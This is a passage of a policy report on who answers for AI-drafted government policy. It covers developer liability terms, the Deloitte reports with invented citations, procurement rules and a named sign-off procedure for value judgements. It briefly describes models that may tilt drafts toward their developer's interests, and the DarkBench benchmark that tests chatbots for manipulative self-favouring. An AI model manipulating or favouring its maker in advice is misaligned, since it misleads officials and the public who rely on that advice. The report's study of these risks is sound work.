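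A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but that doesn't give the people affected by a bad policy anyone to question.

### Who pays when the output is wrong

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied the terms that six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, offered European consumers in November 2025. None of the companies gave any assurance of accuracy. All of them could change the service without notice, and they made users responsible for the output without giving them control over the model or information about how it works. A city could therefore test how a model treats the worst off and soon afterwards be using a different model. Business customers can often choose a fixed version, which they can use until the developer retires it.

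Developers accept little more responsibility in their terms for organisations. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer has to judge whether output suits its purpose and when a person should review it. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". OpenAI used the same words in its terms for US government customers, who could buy its services through the reseller Carahsoft.

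Even a customer who won a claim wouldn't get much. The limits below come from the OpenAI and Anthropic terms already mentioned, from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and, for Google, from a summary by Loyal Agents, an online catalogue of AI companies' terms.

| Terms | Most the developer would pay | For an account that costs $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | $240 |
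| Anthropic, individuals | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | $120 |
| Google, individuals | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more | $240 |
| Anthropic, organisations | 12 months' fees | $240 |

Suppose a city pays $30 a month for each of 50 officials, or $18,000 a year, and an error in a draft leads it to waste $2 million. Under Anthropic's standard terms for organisations, the city could recover at most $18,000. It would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic does not warrant that output is accurate and excludes liability for indirect losses. Local law can override such limits, and a national government may be able to negotiate better terms.

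Developers do accept one large risk, which is that someone claims the output infringes their intellectual property. Anthropic promises to defend paying business customers against such claims, and the limit in the table doesn't apply to that promise. Google Cloud makes a similar promise, and OpenAI's *Service Terms* make one to Enterprise customers. The developer might therefore pay the city's legal costs if the homelessness memo reproduced two pages of a think tank's report, but it would pay nothing if the memo recommended a scheme that the city couldn't staff.

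Copyright claims depend heavily on the training data, which the developer chose and the customer has never seen. So does a model's tendency to omit the worst-off people from its analysis.

### What the models' own rules do to a recommendation

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, calls for models to take an objective point of view by default and to present the main positions fairly where people disagree. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be even-handed about politics and, like a professional who deals with the public, generally not to volunteer political opinions. Businesses that build tools on Claude can change some of these defaults, so an official using one may not know which defaults apply.

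These rules work best on questions that look political. If an official asks whether the city should help people on the street before families facing eviction, a model that follows the rules should present both sides and leave the choice to the official. If the official instead asks it to rank rent subsidies, shelters and supportive housing, the model will probably rank them, although doing so means taking a position on the same question.

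An official who wants the even-handed answer should therefore ask about the value judgement before asking for a ranking. It would be better if models, by default, listed the weights they used and showed which change in them would put a different option first. Refusing to recommend anything wouldn't help much, since officials need recommendations.

### The Deloitte and KPMG reports

A consultancy sells something different from a chatbot subscription. Its clients pay partly for experts who will stand behind the advice.

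Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises people who don't meet the conditions of their unemployment benefits. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book credited to a law professor at his university. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review reported the problem in August. According to iAfrica, Deloitte admitted in a September email to the finance department that generative AI had led to errors in the footnotes and reference list.

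In the corrected version, Deloitte removed the quotation, cut the reference list from 141 works to 127 and disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The employment department held the licence for the model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge thought nobody could trust recommendations based on such a method.

Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, but reports of the amount conflict. iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, but A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000 at the time. The $290,000 is therefore probably the whole fee in US dollars, and the refund was probably smaller.

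At five minutes each, checking all 141 references would have taken just under 12 hours. Even at A$500 an hour, that would have cost about A$5,900, or 1.3 per cent of the fee. The department could also have checked them before publishing.

In the other case, from Canada, Deloitte wrote a 526-page plan for staffing the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador. iAfrica gives the price as $1.2 million and Canadian reports as nearly C$1.6 million, which roughly match if iAfrica means US dollars. In November 2025 The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan cited papers that didn't exist and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. It reissued the plan with corrected citations. iAfrica mentions no refund.

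Deloitte may have had good evidence for its recommendations in both reports, but a client can't easily tell, because the references were supposed to show that evidence. A refund also goes to the client. If the Australian review had led the department to keep an unfair penalty, the people who lost their benefits wouldn't have received any of the money.

KPMG has had similar trouble with a report about AI. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (June 2026) also includes a warning from GPTZero that fabricated citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells software that detects AI text, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning, but anyone can check whether a reference exists.

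### What governments now put in contracts

After the Newfoundland case, the Canadian government changed its request for proposals to make bidders disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", iAfrica reports. The government can also assess the risks of that AI use at any time before or after it awards the contract.

Disclosure helps a client decide which reports to check most carefully. It would have helped the Australian department less, because the department already held the licence for the model, although staff there may not have known how Deloitte was using it. A firm's intentions when it bids are also a poor guide to what its analysts will do months later under deadline pressure. A clause requiring the firm to confirm, on delivery, that a named person had opened every source would be harder to satisfy without deliberate effort.

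In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model doesn't comply. Unlike the standard terms, this puts some of the risk of a model's defaults on the company that set them.

An agency would probably struggle to apply the neutrality standard to the homelessness memo, though, because every set of weights favours somebody. The officials who judge whether a model is neutral work for an administration with its own political views, and a vendor who wants to keep the contract will take those views into account.

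### When the draft is about the developer

Officials in Costa Rica used ChatGPT to draft a law on AI that could bind OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Such a draft could favour the developer even if nobody there interferes. Developers publish a lot of detailed material on AI regulation, and a model may be trained on it or retrieve it in a search. The draft might then, for example, offer voluntary testing, a licensing scheme and public reporting as options, but leave out a law that makes developers pay for harm.

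DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, partly tests for this kind of favouritism. It uses 660 prompts to check chatbots for manipulative behaviour, including a tendency to favour the developer's own products. The researchers tested models from five companies and found this tendency in some of them. But recommending a developer's chatbot is different from recommending the regulation that developer prefers, and the models tested are now old.

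In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that the model should consider the harm its own conduct might cause the company, but should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. This is the right instruction, but it isn't evidence that Claude follows it. An agency could check by asking for the same analysis of a rule several times, changing only which company the rule would hurt most.

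Using models from rival companies would help if each model's output favoured only its own maker, but not where the companies want the same thing, and they may all prefer not to be liable for bad output. For rules about AI, someone with no stake in the industry should therefore list the options before anyone uses a chatbot.

The companies' usage policies apply to customers, so OpenAI's ban on using its models for lobbying does not show whether its own policy staff use them to write proposals.

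### Whether the client should carry it all

Developers have a good case for leaving responsibility with the client. The city knows it has 12 caseworkers, and the developer doesn't. An official chose the prompt, and the mayor can reject the draft. A developer that had to pay for every bad policy would probably stop its models from answering policy questions, or charge far more for the answers. Leaving responsibility with the city is also more democratic, because if OpenAI had to answer for how much weight the city gives its worst-off residents, it would want a say in that decision without having been elected.

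The client can't see much of what it is responsible for. The developer sets the defaults, can measure errors across many thousands of users, and knows when the model is about to change. It can also test the model with much less work. If it takes 100 hours to find out how often a model's criteria omit the worst-off, 1,000 cities testing separately would need 100,000 hours, while the developer could do it once and publish the result. Pandit and colleagues argue that consumers have responsibilities they can't fulfil without breaking the terms. An official whose employer chose the tool, and who has never seen an error rate for it, could easily end up as a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little control over.

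The client should keep the value judgements, because accountability for them depends on having the authority to make them. The developer should answer for what it says, or fails to say, about its product. This would include publishing error rates for the tasks it advertises, describing known defaults and giving notice before it changes the model. If a company sold a tool for writing policy papers and concealed that the tool often invented legal requirements, it would be reasonable to make the company pay for some of the damage.

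Consultancies should accept more responsibility than developers do. Deloitte knew its client, chose how to use the model and charged for expertise, so it should answer for every fact in its reports and for the reasoning behind its recommendations. A consultant can also appear before a committee to explain that reasoning. The department still has to answer for adopting the advice.

Error rates vary with the task, so a figure for summarising reports is a poor guide to how well a model interprets a city charter, and a vendor might report only the most flattering figure. But even a rough figure would be useful. If a model gets 2 per cent of its factual claims wrong, and the errors are independent, a memo with 50 such claims has about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. An official who knew that would have little excuse for not checking the memo.

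## Procedures that tie each judgement to a named person

Checking the facts in the homelessness memo won't show who decided that the city should put its worst-off residents first, so somebody has to write that down at the time. A record of judgements does this by listing each normative judgement in a document, with who made it, when and why. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person adopts the document, or one judgement in it, as their own.

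### From the question to the signature

Before anyone opens a chatbot, the decision-maker, such as a mayor, should write half a page setting out the question, the criteria, their weights and any minimum scores. A mayor who sees an AI draft first will be anchored by its weights, and may be tempted to choose weights that produce a convenient winner. *Generative AI rollout in government*, published in Training Journal, similarly advises officials to do their own thinking first, then use AI to test it.

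To set the weights, the analyst should ask the mayor to choose between concrete outcomes instead of asking for numbers. Would the mayor rather keep three families in their flats or house one man who has slept rough for ten years? What if it were six families? The analyst can turn the answers into a rough range for the weights. The mayor can still change the weights after seeing the draft, but the change gets its own entry and reason, so that readers know the mayor made it after seeing which option was winning.

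The model then writes the draft and marks every normative judgement in it. It helps to tell the model to flag any sentence that a well-informed person with different priorities would have written differently, and to give the best alternative. This should catch not only weights but also definitions of the problem, missing options and claims that the evidence is strong enough.

The model will probably miss some judgements, so a colleague should mark another copy without seeing the model's marks. Comparing the two copies gives a rough estimate of how many judgements both missed. Engineers have used the same method to estimate undiscovered faults in software. Suppose the model marks 12 judgements, the colleague marks 10, and 8 are the same. The model found 80 per cent of the colleague's judgements. If it found 80 per cent of all the judgements, there are 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 in total. Together they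 found 14, so one is probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if both overlook the same judgements, which is likely for values that everyone in the office shares.

Next, an analyst tests how far the recommendation depends on each judgement. For the weight on the worst off, call it w and split the rest equally between people helped and low cost. With the memo's scores, the totals are:

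Rent subsidy: 7 − 4w

Shelters: 6.5 − 1.5w

Supportive housing: 3.5 + 5.5w

Rent subsidies win if w is below 0.2, shelters win between 0.2 and about 0.43, and supportive housing wins above that. A mayor who chose 0.6 doesn't have to defend that exact figure, because 0.5 gives the same winner. The scores need testing too. At w = 0.6, supportive housing would still win if its score for low cost fell from 4 to 0, but it would only tie with shelters if its score for the worst off fell from 9 to 7. The mayor should therefore spend more time checking the evidence for the 9 than the cost estimate.

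Testing one judgement at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Lowering w to 0.5 leaves supportive housing ahead, and so does lowering its score for the worst off to 8. If the analyst makes both changes, supportive housing and shelters tie at 5.75.

A named person then accepts, changes or rejects each judgement and gives a reason in their own words. The model shouldn't write the reason, since it can produce a convincing one for any decision. It shouldn't choose the person either. The Australian Treasury's *Prompting tips* (2025) includes a sample prompt for a first-pass action plan with "responsible parties for each recommendation". This is a useful way to list people to ask, but they haven't yet agreed to be responsible.

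The mayor signs the memo and the record together and adds a note of what they read, such as "I read the memo and the record, and relied on the finance director for the costs." This is more honest than a signature alone, and readers can take questions about costs to somebody who can answer them.

Finally, the office files the prompts, the attached sources, the model's name and version, its unedited output and the later drafts. It may not be able to recreate the output later, because models give varying answers and developers retire old versions. The tool may not keep the prompts long enough either. According to the science department DSIT's 2025 transparency record for Redbox, the system kept what users entered for 30 days, and even administrators couldn't see it. This protects privacy, but if a committee asked for a prompt in the sixth week, the office could provide it only if the official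 had saved a copy.

### The record for the homelessness memo

Suppose the city chooses the smaller version of supportive housing, with 120 flats, and the memo's scores still hold. Part of the record might look like this, with invented names:

| Judgement | Alternatives | Who decided | When | Why | What would change if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is that people have no safe home | Rough sleeping deters shoppers | Ana Petrov, mayor | 2 March, before drafting | "Moving people to an underpass helps nobody" | Moving people on would count as success |
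| The worst off get a weight of 0.6 | 0.2, or equal weights | Ana Petrov, mayor | 2 March, before drafting | "They are the likeliest to die, and other services miss them" | Shelters win below about 0.43, rent subsidies below 0.2 |
| Leave out public housing | Score it as a fourth option | Tom Brandt, head of housing, accepted the draft | 9 March | "We couldn't open it before the grant ends" | Unknown, because nobody has scored it |
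| The evidence justifies a 9 for the worst off | 7 or lower | Joan Mills, research manager, accepted the draft | 10 March | "Four of five studies agree, and the first 60 flats will test it" | A tie with shelters at 7, and shelters win below that |
| People longest on the street get flats first | Sickest first, or a lottery | Ana Petrov, mayor, changed the draft from "sickest first" | 12 March | "After ten years outside, nobody should have to prove they are ill" | The same scheme, with different tenants |

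The last judgement doesn't change which option wins, so anyone who tested only the ranking would consider it unimportant, but it matters a great deal to a sick man who arrived on the street last year.

A line at the end of the memo stating that "a human reviewed this document" would be less useful than this record, since it would be true even if an intern had only corrected the spelling. If a committee later asked why the city put rough sleepers ahead of families, it could use the record to find the mayor and the reason she gave before the draft existed, but the line would not show whom to ask.

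Some government wording doesn't specify which person is responsible for AI-drafted policy. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer on whether that department drafts with AI. The minister wrote that its policy teams may do so, but that any policy document "remains the responsibility of a human". For legislation, he gave responsibility to "a lead human drafter", whom a committee can ask for by name.

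A record that somebody adopted a judgement doesn't prove that the judgement was wise. The mayor's reasons could still be bad, but her opponents would at least know which reasons to dispute.

### What official rules require

*Exploring who is responsible for overseeing and evaluating AI* charts a growing number of AI governance documents in the UK and Ireland, but notes that the number doesn't show whether the documents identify who should oversee AI, or what must happen when it goes wrong. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the tools that turn high-level principles into procedures. A record of judgements would be one of these tools, but the main official rules don't seem to require it.

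*Responsible AI in Action* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation for leaders of regulatory bodies, comes closest to tying each judgement to a named person. Under the guidance, the legally authorised decision-maker remains accountable, and the organisation must document the role AI played in a decision. The ministry's checklist includes audit trails good enough to reconstruct how the organisation reached its decision. The ministry also treats it as a warning sign when regulators can't explain why they accepted or rejected an AI output, which is very close to asking for a reason beside each judgement.

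But the guidance is mainly about decisions such as licences and enforcement. It reminds regulators that members of the public can use section 23 of the Official Information Act to ask how AI influenced a decision affecting them. That section covers decisions about a particular person or organisation, so a man refused a flat could probably use it, but a charity that disliked the memo's weights probably couldn't.

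British officials have several overlapping sets of rules. The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) recommends naming a senior responsible owner for each project that uses AI. Users are responsible for the outputs they use, and the public organisation is ultimately responsible. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Knowledge Hub website had superseded the Playbook (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A month later, the minister answering for the culture department was still citing the Playbook, and the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* included a plan to update a section of the Playbook.

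The Hub does cover policy drafting, through guidance on prompts for ministerial submissions. Officials must read the draft for accuracy and relevance and verify all the sources, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). They could do all of this without noticing the weights. The Hub's general principles, in a July 2026 copy, require people to validate every high-risk decision that AI influences, and the UK Government leaves departments to apply this requirement. The draft guidance reported in September 2026 would make staff responsible for AI-assisted content and decisions.

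Britain also requires central government bodies to publish records of some algorithmic tools. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that deal directly with the public. Its guidance *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* still gave the same two tests in August 2026. The requirement covers a tool that summarises consultation responses, but generally not models that support broad policy-making or a civil servant's occasional use of Copilot to summarise meetings. A tool that helps choose the housing policy for every applicant may therefore not need a public record, even though a tool that scores one applicant for a flat does. Anthropic's usage policy makes a similar distinction.

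Even a published record describes the tool, not the documents that officials write with it. The Redbox record lists the "Head of AI Engineering" as the senior responsible owner, who could explain how the system worked but not why a minister's paper ranked one option first. DSIT made users responsible for their prompts and for how they used the answers. The record lists no external supplier, although AlgorithmWatch reports that Accenture helped to build Redbox. The two may describe different stages of the project. The trade department, DBT, had its own version and said it wasn't designed for tasks that need advanced reasoning, planning or decision-making, which arguably include ranking three uses of a homelessness budget.

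In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget reserves its strictest duties for "high-impact" AI. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, this means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to housing. The memo's definition of AI excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. An agency that used AI to draft a rule ending rent subsidies might therefore argue that an official's judgement was the principal basis for the rule, or that the model was just a feature of its word processor.

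Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact in writing, monitor them and give people meaningful opportunities to intervene, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that they had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance, and must publicly disclose any waivers. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), they report each high-impact use individually. For ordinary staff, the OMB memo encourages agencies to designate "channels for delegating accountability for AI risk", in the words of Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Accountability delegated this way could easily fall on the most junior person in the channel.

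The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on publicly available AI tools forbid staff to copy a model's output directly into public documents, particularly legally binding ones. Staff must also keep unpublished information out of the tools and check the answers for errors and bias. An official who rewords the output seems to satisfy the rule on copying, even if the weight given to each consideration stays the same. The Commission has since built its own tool, GPT@EC, and staff may well have newer instructions for it.

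| Rules | Policy drafting | Who has to answer | What they must disclose or keep | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry for Regulation, New Zealand | Only where it feeds a regulator's decision | The authorised decision-maker | AI's role in the decision, and an audit trail | No penalty in the guidance |
| UK Government, AI Playbook and Hub | Yes, in the Hub | A senior owner for the project, and the user for the output | Openness about AI in official duties, with records for tools covered by the ATRS | Left largely to departments |
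| UK Government, ATRS | Mostly not | A senior owner for the tool, who may appear as a job title | A public record, minus anything exempt from freedom of information | No penalty in the scope policy |
| OMB, M-25-21 | Only if high-impact | Officials the agency designates | High-impact uses and waivers | The agency should stop the use or issue a waiver |
| European Commission, 2023 | Yes, for public tools | Each member of staff | Nothing about individual judgements | General staff discipline |

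Outsiders can sometimes give non-binding rules weight by using them as a standard for criticism. In Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), lawyers assess two Home Office tools against the Playbook's principles and criticise the safeguards that should stop inaccurate information from entering asylum decisions. Their opinion isn't binding.

### Whether naming people changes what they do

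People in other professions have signed for their judgements for a long time, with mixed results.

The most encouraging evidence comes from psychology. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do simulated tasks with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), explains when this is likely to work. People think hardest if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they already think, and those who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

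This is a good reason to assign each judgement before the draft arrives. It also suggests that the mayor shouldn't reveal a favourite to the officials who will score the options.

Surgical checklists show how a required procedure may become mere routine. Before an operation, the team confirms the patient's identity, the surgical site and other details aloud. Haynes and colleagues (2009) followed eight hospitals around the world that introduced such a checklist, and deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where checklists had become a requirement, and found no significant improvement, with deaths falling only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. Perhaps the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The results may also differ because the first study had no control group and the Ontario hospitals had lower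 death rates to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

Auditors provide a closer comparison, because they vouch for documents that other people wrote. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name in 2009. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality and fees both rose afterwards. In the United States, firms have had to name the partner on a public form since 2017, and Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that this changed quality or fees. The two countries' audit systems differ in other ways, so these studies don't establish that signing works and naming alone doesn't.

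An engineer's signature can establish who is responsible for a design without preventing the design from failing. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change in how the walkways hung from the ceiling had doubled the load on some connections, and the engineering firm had approved the drawings without calculating the effect. Missouri's authorities could identify the responsible engineers, and two lost their licences.

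None of these studies tested a record of judgements or a machine-drafted policy, so they support the procedure only indirectly. A city could test it directly by using the record for a randomly chosen half of its memos. It could then compare the two halves on how often officials change a judgement and how well they can explain the recommendation a month later.

### When signing becomes a ritual

After reviewing 50 memos, an official may type "seems reasonable" in every box. In its summary of the New Zealand guidance, the Ministry for Regulation warns that review becomes superficial when staff don't understand the tool, and that "responsibility quietly shifts to the tool". It wants organisations to check both how well the AI performs and how people engage with its outputs.

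An office can use its own records to check whether reviewers are being careful. If officials usually change or reject one judgement in ten, the chance that a careful reviewer would accept 60 in a row is 0.9⁶⁰, or less than 1 in 500. Such a run justifies a conversation with the reviewer, though it doesn't prove carelessness, because the drafts may have been unusually good. The office can also plant a judgement that the mayor is known to oppose and see whether the reviewer notices, as long as somebody removes it before the memo goes out.

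Shorter records also help. If the analyst's tests show that three of 15 judgements affect the recommendation or who benefits from it, those three need written reasons and the other 12 need only a line each.

### Who carries the blame

A record could also make it easier to blame a junior official. A manager might put an analyst's name beside the weight of 0.6 and tell them to sign by five o'clock. If the scheme failed, the manager could then produce the record, and the analyst would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a judgement they had little control over.

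The main protection is a rule that nobody can sign for a judgement they have no power to change. The mayor sets the weights, so an analyst can sign only for the tests. People also need to be able to refuse to sign. If nobody accepts a judgement by the deadline, it should pass up to the decision-maker, never to someone more junior. It helps to record how long each person had to review the material, because an entry showing that an analyst received 400 pages four hours before the deadline will embarrass whoever set it.

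A determined manager can still bully people into signing. But without a record, the manager could also blame the analyst, who would have no dated entry to show a committee.

### Confidential advice and public trust

Officials need to be able to tell ministers that a popular idea is bad, and they may stop putting such advice in writing if they expect it to appear in a newspaper. Prompts can be particularly revealing. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, now superseded, told officials not to use public chatbots for papers on policy changes, because the prompt would reveal what the government intended.

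The city can keep two files. The public file, published with the decision, contains the judgements, the names and the reasons that the city is prepared to defend. The internal file contains the prompts, drafts and franker comments, and follows the same access rules as other internal advice. The ATRS similarly lets departments leave out details that would be exempt from a freedom of information request. Officials will probably still make some frank comments only by phone, but the public file should be worth having because a reason they can't state in public is a poor one for choosing who gets a flat.

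Disclosure can also reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. This could tempt officials to hide AI use even when their work is sound, and if a city punished disclosure, officials would soon disclose less.

However, the experiments also suggest that people lose even more trust when somebody else exposes the AI use, which often happens in government. South Africa's communications department would have had less trouble in April if it had disclosed how it compiled its references. The wording may matter too, though Schilke and Reimann found that different ways of framing the disclosure didn't remove the effect. The old British guidance asked for a footnote with the tool's web address. A note such as "The model compared the options. The mayor set the weights, and her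 reasons are on page 5" gives readers more to judge than the fact that a machine was involved. If trust still falls, that isn't a good reason to hide from residents how the city made its choice.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

In the earlier example, a model cut the time to write and check a memo from 15 hours to six. Suppose the mayor's half page takes 30 minutes and the colleague's marking takes 45. With 14 judgements, testing at five minutes each takes 70 minutes and writing reasons at three minutes each takes 42. Filing takes another ten. The procedure adds about 3.3 hours, so the memo takes 9.3 hours, and the city still saves more than a third of the original time. For a one-page note that used to take two hours, the full procedure would take more time than the model could save.

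A rough rule is to use the full procedure when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it corrects a bad judgement, L is the loss this avoids and c is the cost of the procedure. At $90 an hour, 3.3 hours cost about $300. If one record in 100 prevents a $100,000 mistake, each is worth $1,000 on average. If the memo is about a $5,000 printer, the same odds make it worth at most $50. Some losses are hard to price, so the city should also use the full procedure when a recommendation would affect people's homes, safety or legal rights, or would be difficult to undo.

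A meeting summary needs only the user's name. An ordinary briefing note could list only the one or two judgements its advice depends on most. For a decision like closing the city's shelters, an opponent of the plan should also mark the draft, and the city should publish the record before the council votes.

The level should depend on what would happen if someone adopted the recommendation, whatever software produced it. A human analyst's memo about closing shelters needs a record just as much as an AI-drafted one. The author shouldn't choose the level alone, because the author would save the most time from a lower one. The city could also apply the full procedure to a random one in 20 of its routine notes. With 400 notes a year, this would take about 66 hours and would show whether important judgements were being missed in documents that nobody thought worth checking.
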